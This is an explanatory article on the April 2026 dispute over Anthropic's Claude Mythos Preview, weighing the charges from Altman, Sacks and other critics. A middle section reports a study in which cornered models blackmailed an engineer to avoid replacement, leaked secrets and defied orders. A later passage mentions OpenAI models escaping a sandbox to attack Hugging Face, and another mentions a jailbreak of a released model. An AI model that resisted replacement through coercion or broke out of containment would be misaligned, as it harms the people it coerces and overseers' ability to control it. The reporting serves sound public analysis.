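# Criticism of Anthropic's claims for Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

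## What Anthropic announced and who objected

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model from the American AI company Anthropic. When Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, it said it would not put the model on general sale because the model was so good at finding and attacking flaws in software. It instead gave selected companies and software maintainers access for defensive work, through a programme named Project Glasswing. Within days, AI researchers, security practitioners and investors were criticising the announcement, and the head of OpenAI, a rival company, joined them later that month. Some critics doubted that the model was much of an advance. Others did not dispute its ability but objected to how Anthropic had presented it or to Anthropic's decision to keep it from the public.

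### The security terms

The argument uses a few terms from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, usually a mistake in the code, that an attacker might be able to use. An exploit is a working way to use it. Someone who has found a vulnerability does not necessarily have an exploit, just as a burglar who finds a faulty latch may find the window too small to climb through. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement, defines a zero-day as a flaw "previously unknown to the software's developers". A patch is a repair, and it protects only the users who install it.

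A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts what the code inside it can reach. Web browsers run each page's code in one, so an attacker who exploits one flaw in the browser still needs another to reach the rest of the computer. AI developers also use the word for the closed environments where they test models.

A false positive is a report of a flaw that does not exist. A tool that flags all code as flawed misses nothing but is useless, so a count of detected flaws means little without a count of false alarms. A scaffold is the set of tools, instructions and checks used with a model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the technical post that Anthropic's own testers published on the day of the announcement, described a simple one. The testers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection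 and gave the model a paragraph essentially asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to contain an interesting bug. Separate copies of the model then worked on separate files, starting with the likeliest, and a final copy judged whether each resulting report was real and worth attention.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Anyone could use a copy to inspect their own software or someone else's.

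### The claims of 7 April

Anthropic's broadest claim was that AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than "all but the most skilled humans". As evidence, it reported that it had used Mythos Preview over the previous few weeks to identify thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, in every major operating system, every major web browser and a range of other important software. The oldest it cited had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

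Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview found almost all of the flaws with no human help after the first instruction. They said Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked it in the evening for a way to take over a program remotely, and woke up to a complete, working exploit. They reported that the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a success rate near zero at writing exploits on its own. They said Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for such work, and attributed the skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. In the post, they called the result "a watershed moment for security".

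Outsiders could check very little of this at the time. Over 99% of the vulnerabilities had no patch yet, and publishing the details would help attackers, so the testers described many of their findings only in general terms. They conceded that this made some of the claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes, short strings of characters computed from the documents they were withholding. Nobody can recover the text from a hash, but once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the company already had the document in April. The testers promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software.

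The figure of "thousands" was partly an extrapolation on launch day, as the post stated. Outside contractors had manually reviewed 198 of the model's reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. From that sample, Carlini and colleagues projected more than a thousand further critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity, if the rate held.

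Anthropic also published a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks. It was 244 pages long (Ars Technica, *AI on the couch*, 2026) and, according to the newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the first that Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling.

### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic named twelve launch partners for Project Glasswing, including itself. The others were Apple, the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could scan their own code and the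 open-source code they rely on.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model. It also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security, with $2.5 million going to the projects Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They could buy access directly from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the launch partners.

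These terms matter to the later charges of self-interest because Glasswing was a defensive programme with substantial funding that also introduced some of the world's largest software buyers to an expensive product. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available, but said it eventually wanted customers to use "Mythos-class models at scale", once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. It also promised a public report on the programme's results within 90 days.

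### The alarm

Much of the criticism responded to the reaction to the announcement as much as to the announcement itself. Thomas Friedman, a columnist at the *New York Times*, called Anthropic's decision a "terrifying warning sign" and wrote that, if the tool became widely available, every criminal, terrorist organisation and country would be able to hack any major infrastructure system. Newport cites this passage in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, along with a headline on whether the model was an "AI nightmare waiting to happen". By 13 April, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) was describing an "industrywide panic" in the *Fortune* article *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*.

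Government officials in several countries also met banks to gauge their exposure, and by early May the White House was considering rules on how laboratories release new models after safety testing, according to *Security Experts Pour Cold Water On Claude Mythos Hacking Apocalypse*, an article relaying Reuters reporting.

Anthropic had written that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe" if careless or hostile actors gained such capabilities. This language was strong, but milder than Friedman's. Anthropic's testers expected a tumultuous transition, in which attackers might gain in the short term, followed by a lasting advantage for defenders. An objection that applies to Friedman's newspaper column may therefore not apply to the technical post.

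### The critics, by date

The earliest detailed objections came on about 8 or 9 April from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known partly for his long record of criticising claims for large language models. He argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that one of the tests had been artificially easy, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos Preview was only incrementally better than its predecessors. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote, though he granted that the demonstration showed a need to get regulation and technical defences in order.

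By 9 April the security company AISLE had published Stanislav Fort's study *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort gave small, cheap models the pieces of code that contained some of Anthropic's showcase bugs, and found that they recovered much of the same analysis. The study argues that the system around the model matters more than the model. This is also AISLE's commercial case, as the company runs its own AI system for finding and patching vulnerabilities. The study included full transcripts, so readers could inspect the evidence without trusting the firm.

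Yann LeCun responded to AISLE's post in the week of the announcement. telecomlive's *Meta's most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun calls Anthropic's…* quotes his verdict on X, "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion". LeCun is a pioneer of modern deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist. He is now a professor at New York University and executive chairman of his own company, AMI Labs, according to the biographical note in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026). On 1 April, six days before Anthropic's announcement, he told an audience that large language models are not the future of AI, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). A language model with alarming new skills would fit poorly with that view.

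David Sacks, a venture capitalist, discussed Mythos Preview in April on *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts, and pointed to Anthropic's history of warnings. He was then co-chair, with Michael Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a committee that makes recommendations. He had previously been the White House "AI and crypto czar", but Reuters reported on 26 March that he was stepping down. Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, explained that he had been a special government employee, a status limited to 130 days' service. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by Revolving Door Project, a watchdog hostile to Sacks, describes his extensive investments in AI and cryptocurrency.

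On 13 April *Fortune* carried two more objections. David Lindner, chief information security officer at the security company Contrast Security, told the magazine that the industry had never had trouble finding vulnerabilities: "We actually have a pile of them that we just don't fix." The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen asked whether Anthropic was really holding the model back for safety or because it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone.

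Marcus Hutchins made an argument similar to Lindner's, as Red Hot Cyber's *AI and Security* (2026) reported on 16 April. Hutchins, the British malware analyst who stopped the WannaCry outbreak, is principal threat researcher at the security firm Expel (Scholes, *AI malware*, 2026). He argues that vulnerabilities persist because nobody pays enough for people to look for them, and that attackers mostly prefer phishing and other deception to sophisticated technical attacks.

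Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI and Anthropic's most direct competitor among these critics, was the last to object. He accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing in the 21 April episode of the Core Memory podcast, *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026).

On the question of cheaper models, several prominent sceptics who agreed within a week were relying on something close to a single experiment. *Are Mythos Cyber Capabilities Overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traced the arguments of several of them, including Marcus, Newport and the security expert Bruce Schneier, back to AISLE's one study. Newport, a computer scientist and author, counted the study twice. He presented a finding by the head of the AI company Hugging Face as separate from Fort's, but the words he quoted are Fort's own.

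### Four questions in one dispute

The critics were not all denying the same thing, and their objections become easier to judge once separated into four questions.

One question is whether the ability is real. Few of the critics contested this outright, and Fort, whose study many of them drew on, wrote that the kind of results Anthropic described "are real". Patched bugs and tests by people outside the company could settle the question.

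A model can find real flaws without being the first or only one to do so, so testing whether Mythos Preview's ability was unprecedented requires comparing it with older and cheaper models. Newport pointed out that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 zero-days, in almost the same words.

Altman and Sacks questioned whether Anthropic's presentation was fair, as did Marcus in his complaint about the easy test. A company can describe a real advance misleadingly or profit from a true warning, so exposing its motive does not show that the warning is false. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* said both that Anthropic's caution "may be justified" and that the launch had "elements of a publicity stunt". Lindner and Hutchins also questioned the presentation, since they disputed how much the ability mattered rather than whether it existed. They pointed to unrepaired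 flaws, but a backlog of known vulnerabilities is tolerable while few people can write exploits for them, and Anthropic was claiming that this had changed.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic was right to restrict access. Carlini and colleagues wanted defenders to have a head start before similar models became common. Lindner thought any head start would be short, and predicted a Chinese equivalent in five or six months and an open-source one within a year or two. Fort worried about the harm to defenders outside the programme, and warned that describing one restricted model as indispensable could discourage organisations from adopting security tools they could already get.

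## Sam Altman's charge of fear-based marketing

Altman objected both to how Anthropic presented Mythos Preview and to who got access to it. He raised these objections on 21 April, two weeks after the announcement, when he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went on the journalist Ashlee Vance's podcast, Core Memory, to look back over their company's first ten years. The 90-minute conversation also covered OpenAI's restructuring, robots and the recent attacks on Altman's home.

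Altman said some people have long "wanted to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group of people". He acknowledged that "some of it's real" and that there would be "legitimate safety concerns". But he thought that for people who want to control AI because "we're the trustworthy people", fear-based marketing was "probably the most effective way to justify that". He described a company that says it has built a bomb and is about to drop it on people's heads, then offers to sell them a shelter for $100 million, "but only if we pick you as a customer". Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* took these quotations from Business Insider.

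The two companies were already quarrelling in public. In February Altman had called Anthropic "dishonest" and "authoritarian" in a post on X about its Super Bowl advertisements, as Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026) reported.

### Motive, exaggeration and access

"Fear-based marketing" could mean that Anthropic had a hidden aim, exaggerated the danger, or used the danger to shut people out, and each accusation needs its own evidence.

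Altman spoke conditionally about Anthropic's aims, saying that if a group wanted AI for itself, frightening people would be a good way to get it. That is a reasonable remark about tactics, and it would hold even if nobody at Anthropic wanted that. He had worked with several of Anthropic's founders at OpenAI and may have been drawing on that experience, but in the quoted remarks he cited no document, decision or conversation showing what they wanted.

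In the quoted remarks, Altman never disputes that the model could do what Anthropic reported, and his comparison works only if the bomb is real, although Neowin introduced him as "unconvinced by Anthropic's claims about Mythos". He was better placed than most critics to dispute those claims. AI laboratories use their own unreleased models for weeks before the public sees them, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within days of the podcast. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), security tests soon suggested that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs.

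By June, OpenAI was comparing its next flagship model with Anthropic's. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI's launch post for the model, advertised results "competitive with Mythos Preview" on the ExploitBench benchmark, using about a third as many output tokens. The comparison would do little to promote OpenAI's model if Anthropic's claims for Mythos Preview were empty.

Altman's complaint about access was his best supported, since a security team outside Glasswing could not simply buy the model. OpenAI had set out a contrary policy a week before the podcast, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and said it was extending its own scheme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. The post did not name Anthropic. People with no competing model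 to sell could also worry about defenders who lacked access.

### The bomb shelter and Glasswing's terms

The $100 million in Altman's comparison matches the amount Anthropic was giving Glasswing participants in usage credits, which Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported at the launch. Nobody had to pay that much for access. Spread evenly over the fifty or so organisations with access, the credits would come to about $2 million each. At the later price of $125 per million output tokens, a customer would have to generate 800 billion output tokens to run up a $100 million bill.

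Altman's criticism was stronger on what would happen after the credits ran out. The credits worked partly as a free trial, because a participant that had built Mythos Preview into its security work would then have to pay a high price to keep using it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it charged a fifth of Mythos Preview's price for input and about a quarter for output.

OpenAI was doing something similar on a smaller scale. In February it opened its scheme for security researchers and committed $10 million in credits for its own models (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Joining Glasswing also did not tie a company to Anthropic. Cisco, a launch partner, supplied a testimonial for OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the 7 May post introducing a competing product.

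The bomb is the weaker half of Altman's comparison, because the flaws that Anthropic reported were in the software before Mythos Preview existed, and Anthropic had held the model back instead of threatening to release it. Altman is still partly right, because a tool that finds old flaws cheaply makes them more dangerous, and Anthropic was selling protection from the tool it had made. But the same is true of any company that sells both a capable model and security services built on it.

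OpenAI is such a company, and its own sales material drew on the same fear, though more mildly. If Anthropic's announcement was fear-based marketing, so was this material. In February, OpenAI warned that many models with cyber skills, some of them open-weight, would soon be widely available, and gave this as a reason to get its own models to defenders first. Its 7 May post included a testimonial from an executive at the security firm Snyk, who said that "attackers are already weaponizing frontier models" and called the partnership with OpenAI "a strategic necessity".

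### OpenAI's own restricted releases

OpenAI had a longer history of holding models back than Altman's remarks suggested. In February 2019 it published only a smaller version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would misuse the full one. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November.

The closer parallel began on 5 February 2026, two months before Anthropic's announcement, with OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Altman wrote on X that it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on its Preparedness Framework, an internal scale of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks but was taking "a precautionary approach" (Fortune, 2026). The same day, it opened Trusted Access for Cyber, under which security workers who prove their identity meet fewer refusals.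 Researchers who wanted still more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only programme.

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security tasks and can analyse compiled software without the source code. At first, OpenAI offered it only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Two days later, OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

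On 30 April, nine days after the podcast, Altman said that GPT-5.5-Cyber would go first "to critical cyber defenders". According to *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too*, he was now doing what he had criticised.

That is only partly right, because the two companies were restricting different things. OpenAI set out three levels of access on 7 May and illustrated them with a published vulnerability in React, a widely used web-programming tool. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused requests for a working exploit or offered harmless alternatives. For a user in the trusted-access scheme, the same model wrote the exploit and a practice target to run it on, but refused to run it against a live system. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber did that. OpenAI said it had trained this first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more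 capable than GPT-5.5.

Anyone could buy GPT-5.5 with its safeguards on, and OpenAI loosened them only for people it had vetted. Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale. Both companies accepted that a model could be too dangerous to offer everyone without safeguards, but they disagreed about whether the safeguards were ready. OpenAI wrote on 14 April that its existing ones reduced the risk enough for broad release, and that it expected versions of them to suffice for more powerful future models. Anthropic was still waiting for safeguards it could rely on. Whether they were ready is a technical question, and Altman's quoted remarks offer no evidence on it.

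Altman's gibe about picking customers is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI had promised "clear, objective criteria" in place of arbitrary choices, and its scheme was far larger than Anthropic's. But it still chose which organisations got top-level access, and it reserved the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. The restriction mattered more after an update on 22 June gave OpenAI's vetted users a Mythos-class tool. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that the updated model scored slightly above Anthropic's later Mythos 5 at reproducing known vulnerabilities.

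The first release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June looks like the most direct parallel, since this time OpenAI held back the general-purpose model, at the US government's request. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* put the number of approved organisations at around 20, fewer than Anthropic had approved in April. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved access customer by customer. OpenAI publicly objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July, after the government agreed.

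The restriction is poor evidence of hypocrisy, because OpenAI accepted it under official pressure and argued against it. But the same post gave a second reason for going slowly, which Anthropic could have given in nearly the same words in April. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of "critical", the Preparedness Framework level above "high", and added that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model. It cited this uncertainty and the model's "broader step change in capabilities" to explain its stronger safeguards and phased release.

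### What commercial interest can show

Both companies stood to gain from what they said. Anthropic had a powerful model to sell, and OpenAI was about to launch a competitor. By October both were considering share sales that could value them at a trillion dollars, according to Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that a sincere warning about AI can still work as advertising, whether or not the speaker intends it, because a technology that could end civilisation must also be able to handle work emails.

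A sales motive gives readers a reason to discount a company's claims. A claim is stronger evidence the more likely the company is to make it when it is true than when it is false, and a sales motive reduces that difference by making false claims more likely. In the extreme case, a company would announce a dangerous model whether or not it had one, and readers would learn nothing from the announcement. Even then, a critic would need other evidence to show that Anthropic's warnings were false.

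Readers have less reason to discount evidence that outsiders can check, because a company that invents a bug in someone else's software could quickly be exposed by the people who maintain it. When Altman spoke, Anthropic was still withholding the details of most of its findings, so readers had to take a good deal on trust and it was fair to question the company's motive. Motive became less important as bugs were fixed and Anthropic could publish the details. The same distinction applies to Altman's charge. As a rival, he had reason to belittle Mythos Preview whatever its merits, so his general verdict carries little weight, but anyone can compare his $100 million figure with Glasswing's terms.

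Anthropic's decision not to sell the model is also some evidence of sincerity, because the company gave up revenue. The amount depends on whether it had the computing capacity to serve more customers, which Andreessen had already questioned.

In October, the blogger Scott Alexander made the broadest case against the commercial explanation in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He points out that researchers with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had published at AI conferences, more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. He also shows that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In a 2017 interview, while working at OpenAI, Amodei talked about getting AI organisations to cooperate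 on safety.

These are good reasons to doubt that Anthropic's leaders invented their fears to win customers. They do not show whether the company described Mythos Preview accurately. The surveyed researchers answered a question about extinction, two years before the model became publicly known. People who have expected a danger for a decade may also be quick to see it in an ambiguous test result.

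Altman has also warned about AI's dangers, once writing that it might be "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* contrasted that line with his call in April to "de-escalate the rhetoric". He returned to the question of control in an August interview with the podcaster David Senra, warning against leaving AI to a handful of companies or people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (2026). Concern about control is the part of his April complaint that depends least on whether Anthropic exaggerated, because even an accurate warning can concentrate power in the company that issues it.

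Amodei addressed the general complaint that month without naming Altman, though he changed the subject more than he answered the charge. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, he said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. He wrote that people should be making that criticism "instead of all this stuff about messaging and marketing".

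Amodei's past can also count against him. Marcus noted in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Amodei and Jack Clark, who both later moved to Anthropic, helped write OpenAI's 2019 post on GPT-2. He took the post's resemblance to the Mythos announcement as a sign of a practised routine. Alexander describes Amodei at OpenAI as anxious "to the point of paranoia", constantly insisting that the company's work was too dangerous to release. On that account, Amodei was sincere in 2019 and probably in 2026, but someone who worries so readily may also raise false alarms.

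## David Sacks's charge that Anthropic had cried wolf before

David Sacks said in the *All-In* episode of 10 April, eleven days before Altman's interview, that Anthropic had a "proven pattern of using fear as a way to market their new products". He also said that this time the warning was probably real, but that point was repeated less widely.

### What Sacks said in April

StationLM's *Anthropic's $30B Ramp, Mythos Doomsday, OpenClaw Ankled, Iran War Ceasefire, Israel's Influence* (2026) includes a transcript of the episode. In it, Sacks says Anthropic has proved very good at two things, releasing products and scaring people, and that it tends to accompany a new model with a study of the worst thing the technology could lead to. He had asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, for examples of Anthropic's scare tactics, and says they form a pattern. He adds that he is "not saying it's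 not sincere".

He then put the cyber warning "more on the legitimate side". He reasoned that as models get better at writing code, they also get better at finding bugs, including vulnerabilities, and at combining these into an exploit. Sacks expected a one-time catch-up period of about six months, during which AI would find flaws that had been dormant for as long as 20 years. He thought Chinese open-weight models were about six months behind, so he supported giving software companies early access and urged every company with a large code base to use the time. He said there would be no doomsday if they all did their job.

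This reasoning makes it likely that some model would soon reach the level Anthropic described, but it does not show that Mythos Preview had done so. Sacks cited no test of the model and gave the company "the benefit of the doubt" on that point.

Sacks asked whether Anthropic was "crying wolf" and spoke of its "chicken little routine". His co-host Jason Calacanis used the full phrase, "the boy who cried wolf", in a question to another co-host, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya. Palihapitiya answered that the announcement was "mostly theater", but Sacks concluded the opposite.

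Some coverage left out Sacks's concession. On the day of the episode, Small (2026) in *Entrepreneur* listed him among critics who accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", under a summary line about a "big marketing ploy". Sacks had made the regulatory capture accusation six months earlier, but in the podcast's discussion of Mythos Preview he backed the restricted release.

### The blackmail study

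Sacks's favourite example was an experiment from 2025, which he called "embarrassing to the level of being a hoax". It first appeared in the system card for Anthropic's Claude 4 models. The programmer Simon Willison recounted in a post titled *Agentic Misalignment* that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it with another AI system and was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

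Anthropic then tried similar scenarios on 16 models from several developers and reported the results in *Agentic Misalignment*. In at least some cases, models from every developer blackmailed officials or leaked secrets to competitors when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. They often did so despite direct orders not to. In one variant, Anthropic told Claude to judge, before acting, whether it was in a test. Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real, which is some evidence that it was not just playing along with an obvious fiction.

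Anthropic's own conclusions were fairly modest. It said it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments, and it advised caution about giving models sensitive information with little human oversight. The researchers also acknowledged that real deployments usually offer other options, whereas they had forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm", as Fortune (2025) reported that June.

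Sacks said Anthropic had "reverse engineered" the result, prompting the model more than 200 times until it got the headlines it wanted. He added that a year later, open-weight models of the same ability were common and he knew of no case of blackmail outside a test.

The first complaint has better support than Sacks offered. In March, Willison (2026) quoted a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team who had told the writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with "results that are visceral enough to land with people". So at least one person on the team understood the drama as deliberate. But the intended audience was policymakers, which fits a charge of lobbying better than one of selling products. A vivid demonstration can also be accurate, and rival companies' models misbehaved as well.

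The second complaint treats a stress test as a forecast. A crash test shows what happens to a car when it hits a wall, and its result is valid even if drivers seldom hit walls. The blackmail study likewise measured how often cornered models resort to blackmail. The rate in ordinary use is that figure multiplied by how often models are cornered. If one deployment in a million recreated the scenario, and the model resorted to blackmail half the time, there would be one case in every two million deployments. Sacks partly allowed for this, since he said the absence of cases counted against the study if it was "true in the sense of being a likely outcome", but Anthropic had not claimed that blackmail was likely.

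A year without known cases does suggest that the situation is rare, or that models in real use usually find a less drastic option. It is weak evidence about what a model with no other option would do, because victims of blackmail may keep quiet and developers may have trained later models against the behaviour. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic conceded much of the underlying worry. It wrote that what such a test means depends on whether a similar setup could plausibly arise in a real deployment, and on whether the model acts as it would outside the test. It added that simulated deployments are "never perfect replicas of real ones".

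Three months after the podcast, OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, as Kahn (2026) mentions in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* The incident does not vindicate the 2025 scenario, because it did not involve blackmail or happen in ordinary commercial use. But it does make "hoax" a poor word for research into whether AI models might do serious harm that nobody asked for.

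### What a record of false alarms can show

A record of false alarms should lower trust in the next alarm. Suppose, for example, that 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous and a company warns about 9 of them. If it also warns about 9 of the 90 harmless models, half of its warnings are correct, but if it warns about 45 of the harmless models, only one in six is correct.

One in six is well below a half, but it is higher than the one in ten that applied before the company said anything. A warning from a company that often gives false alarms therefore still increases the probability of danger a little, as long as the company warns more often when the danger is real than when it is not.

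Outside evidence can quickly outweigh the record. If an independent test is ten times as likely to be positive for a dangerous model as for a harmless one, a positive result raises that one-in-six chance to two in three. Three days after the episode, Britain's AI Security Institute published an analysis that largely supported Anthropic's assessment, according to *Anthropic's Mythos AI heralds a new era of cybersecurity* (2026).

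A low probability can also justify acting when the precaution is easy to take and the possible damage is large. Sacks reasoned this way, saying that even if the announcement was "total theater", "we can't take the risk".

The charge assumes that the earlier alarms were false, and the case for that is weaker than "proven pattern" implies. Sacks said there had been "a whole bunch" of them, but the blackmail study was the only one he described in the discussion, and it contained no prediction that has since failed.

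Palihapitiya gave a better example, GPT-2, which OpenAI held back while Amodei worked there. He said people had feared a torrent of spam and misinformation, and the release turned out to be a "nothing burger". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *Claude Mythos #2* that GPT-2 was harmless, but argues that OpenAI had said only that the model could be dangerous, did not know what people might do with it, and had no pressing reason to release it. He rejects the idea that people may warn of a danger only once, and says each alarm should be judged by what was known at the time: "Sometimes it was wise but incorrect." That is a fair defence of OpenAI's judgement in 2019. GPT-2 still belongs in the record, because a company whose warnings are wrong often enough is a poor guide to which models are dangerous, even if each warning was reasonable when it was made.

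A false alarm is also hard to distinguish from a warning that worked. If companies patch their software because of a warning and no disaster follows, the warning will look exaggerated. Two months after the announcement, Marcus reminded readers that he had told them not to panic and noted that the world had not ended. Zvi had predicted in April that people would draw this conclusion if Project Glasswing succeeded. One would expect no catastrophe whether Marcus was right or Glasswing succeeded, so the lack of one is not enough by itself to tell which explanation is correct.

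Sceptics' past statements were also questioned. Zvi quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who wrote that people "in positions of authority" had recently said that models with Mythos Preview's capabilities would not be coming. Ball did not name them. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* mentioned Sacks by name and said that what he once dismissed as the "doomer industrial complex" now included a growing number of federal agencies and Trump administration officials.

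### From "regulatory capture" to a "DMV for AI"

Sacks had been attacking Anthropic for months before Mythos Preview. On 14 October 2025, while he was still White House AI czar, he replied on X to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held it principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator has come to serve the companies it oversees. In Sacks's version, Anthropic frightens the government into passing rules so strict that only Anthropic can easily comply, and its smaller competitors disappear.

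The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys". His firm, Greylock, had invested in the company, according to Fortune (2025). In late March 2026, less than two weeks before the Mythos announcement, Benzinga quoted Sacks calling Anthropic "a political operation that's willing to get down and dirty". This hostility gives more weight to his concession in April, when he did not dismiss the company's warning.

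The two sides reversed positions in June, after testers found a way around the safeguards (a jailbreak) on Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model Anthropic had released. Coinlive reported that Anthropic called the flaw "not serious", while Sacks sided with the government and the testers, who considered it serious. On *All-In* he said that Amazon had found the jailbreak and told the administration, and that Amodei had played down the risk even after the Treasury Secretary phoned him. He said Anthropic withdrew the model only when a formal export-control letter arrived. Shortform's summary of the episode, *World's First Trillionaire, Anthropic Fable Banned, The New Oligarchs, Iran Peace Deal* (2026), also records his complaint that Anthropic had shared Mythos Preview with about 50 companies without consulting the White House. One of them was South Korea's SK Telecom, which US officials suspected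 of having ties to China.

This episode fits badly with the pattern Sacks described in April. A company that always exaggerates danger to promote its models would be unlikely to play down a flaw in its newest one. He could reply that Anthropic says whatever helps its sales, talking up the danger of a model it is withholding and playing it down for one it is selling. But that is a different theory from a habit of scaremongering, and the events fit equally well with Anthropic having honestly judged the jailbreak to be minor. Sacks's position in June also assumed that Mythos-class models were dangerous, because bypassing a model's safeguards matters only if the model can do harm without them.

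The argument about regulation resumed in August, when the investor Gavin Baker criticised Amodei on *All-In* and Sacks repeated the capture charge. Amodei answered on X that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the leading AI companies and favour smaller ones. Kahn explains that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or level of spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. These exemptions are the best evidence against the capture charge, because a rule cannot harm a startup that is exempt from it. They offer less protection to a challenger that is big enough to cross the threshold but much smaller than Anthropic.

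Sacks replied that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He wrote that models would wait in line for approval while China adopted no such constraints. Kahn thought the comparison worked against Sacks, because most people support licensing drivers and regulated industries can still be competitive. San Francisco, for example, has more than 3,000 restaurants, all subject to food-safety rules. Kahn also pointed out that China already has some AI laws stricter than America's. Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026) reports that Sacks was still arguing later that week against an AI regulator, in this case one modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. He said it would in practice be a government agency with power to approve models before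 release.

Over these ten months, Sacks did not change his mind about Anthropic's motives or about a standing regulator. He can defend the June intervention without contradicting himself, because acting on one reported flaw is different from making every model wait for approval. But he now treated the danger as real. In August he wrote that Amodei considered frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies considered it "too powerful to centralize".

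## The bugs Anthropic published and what practitioners made of them

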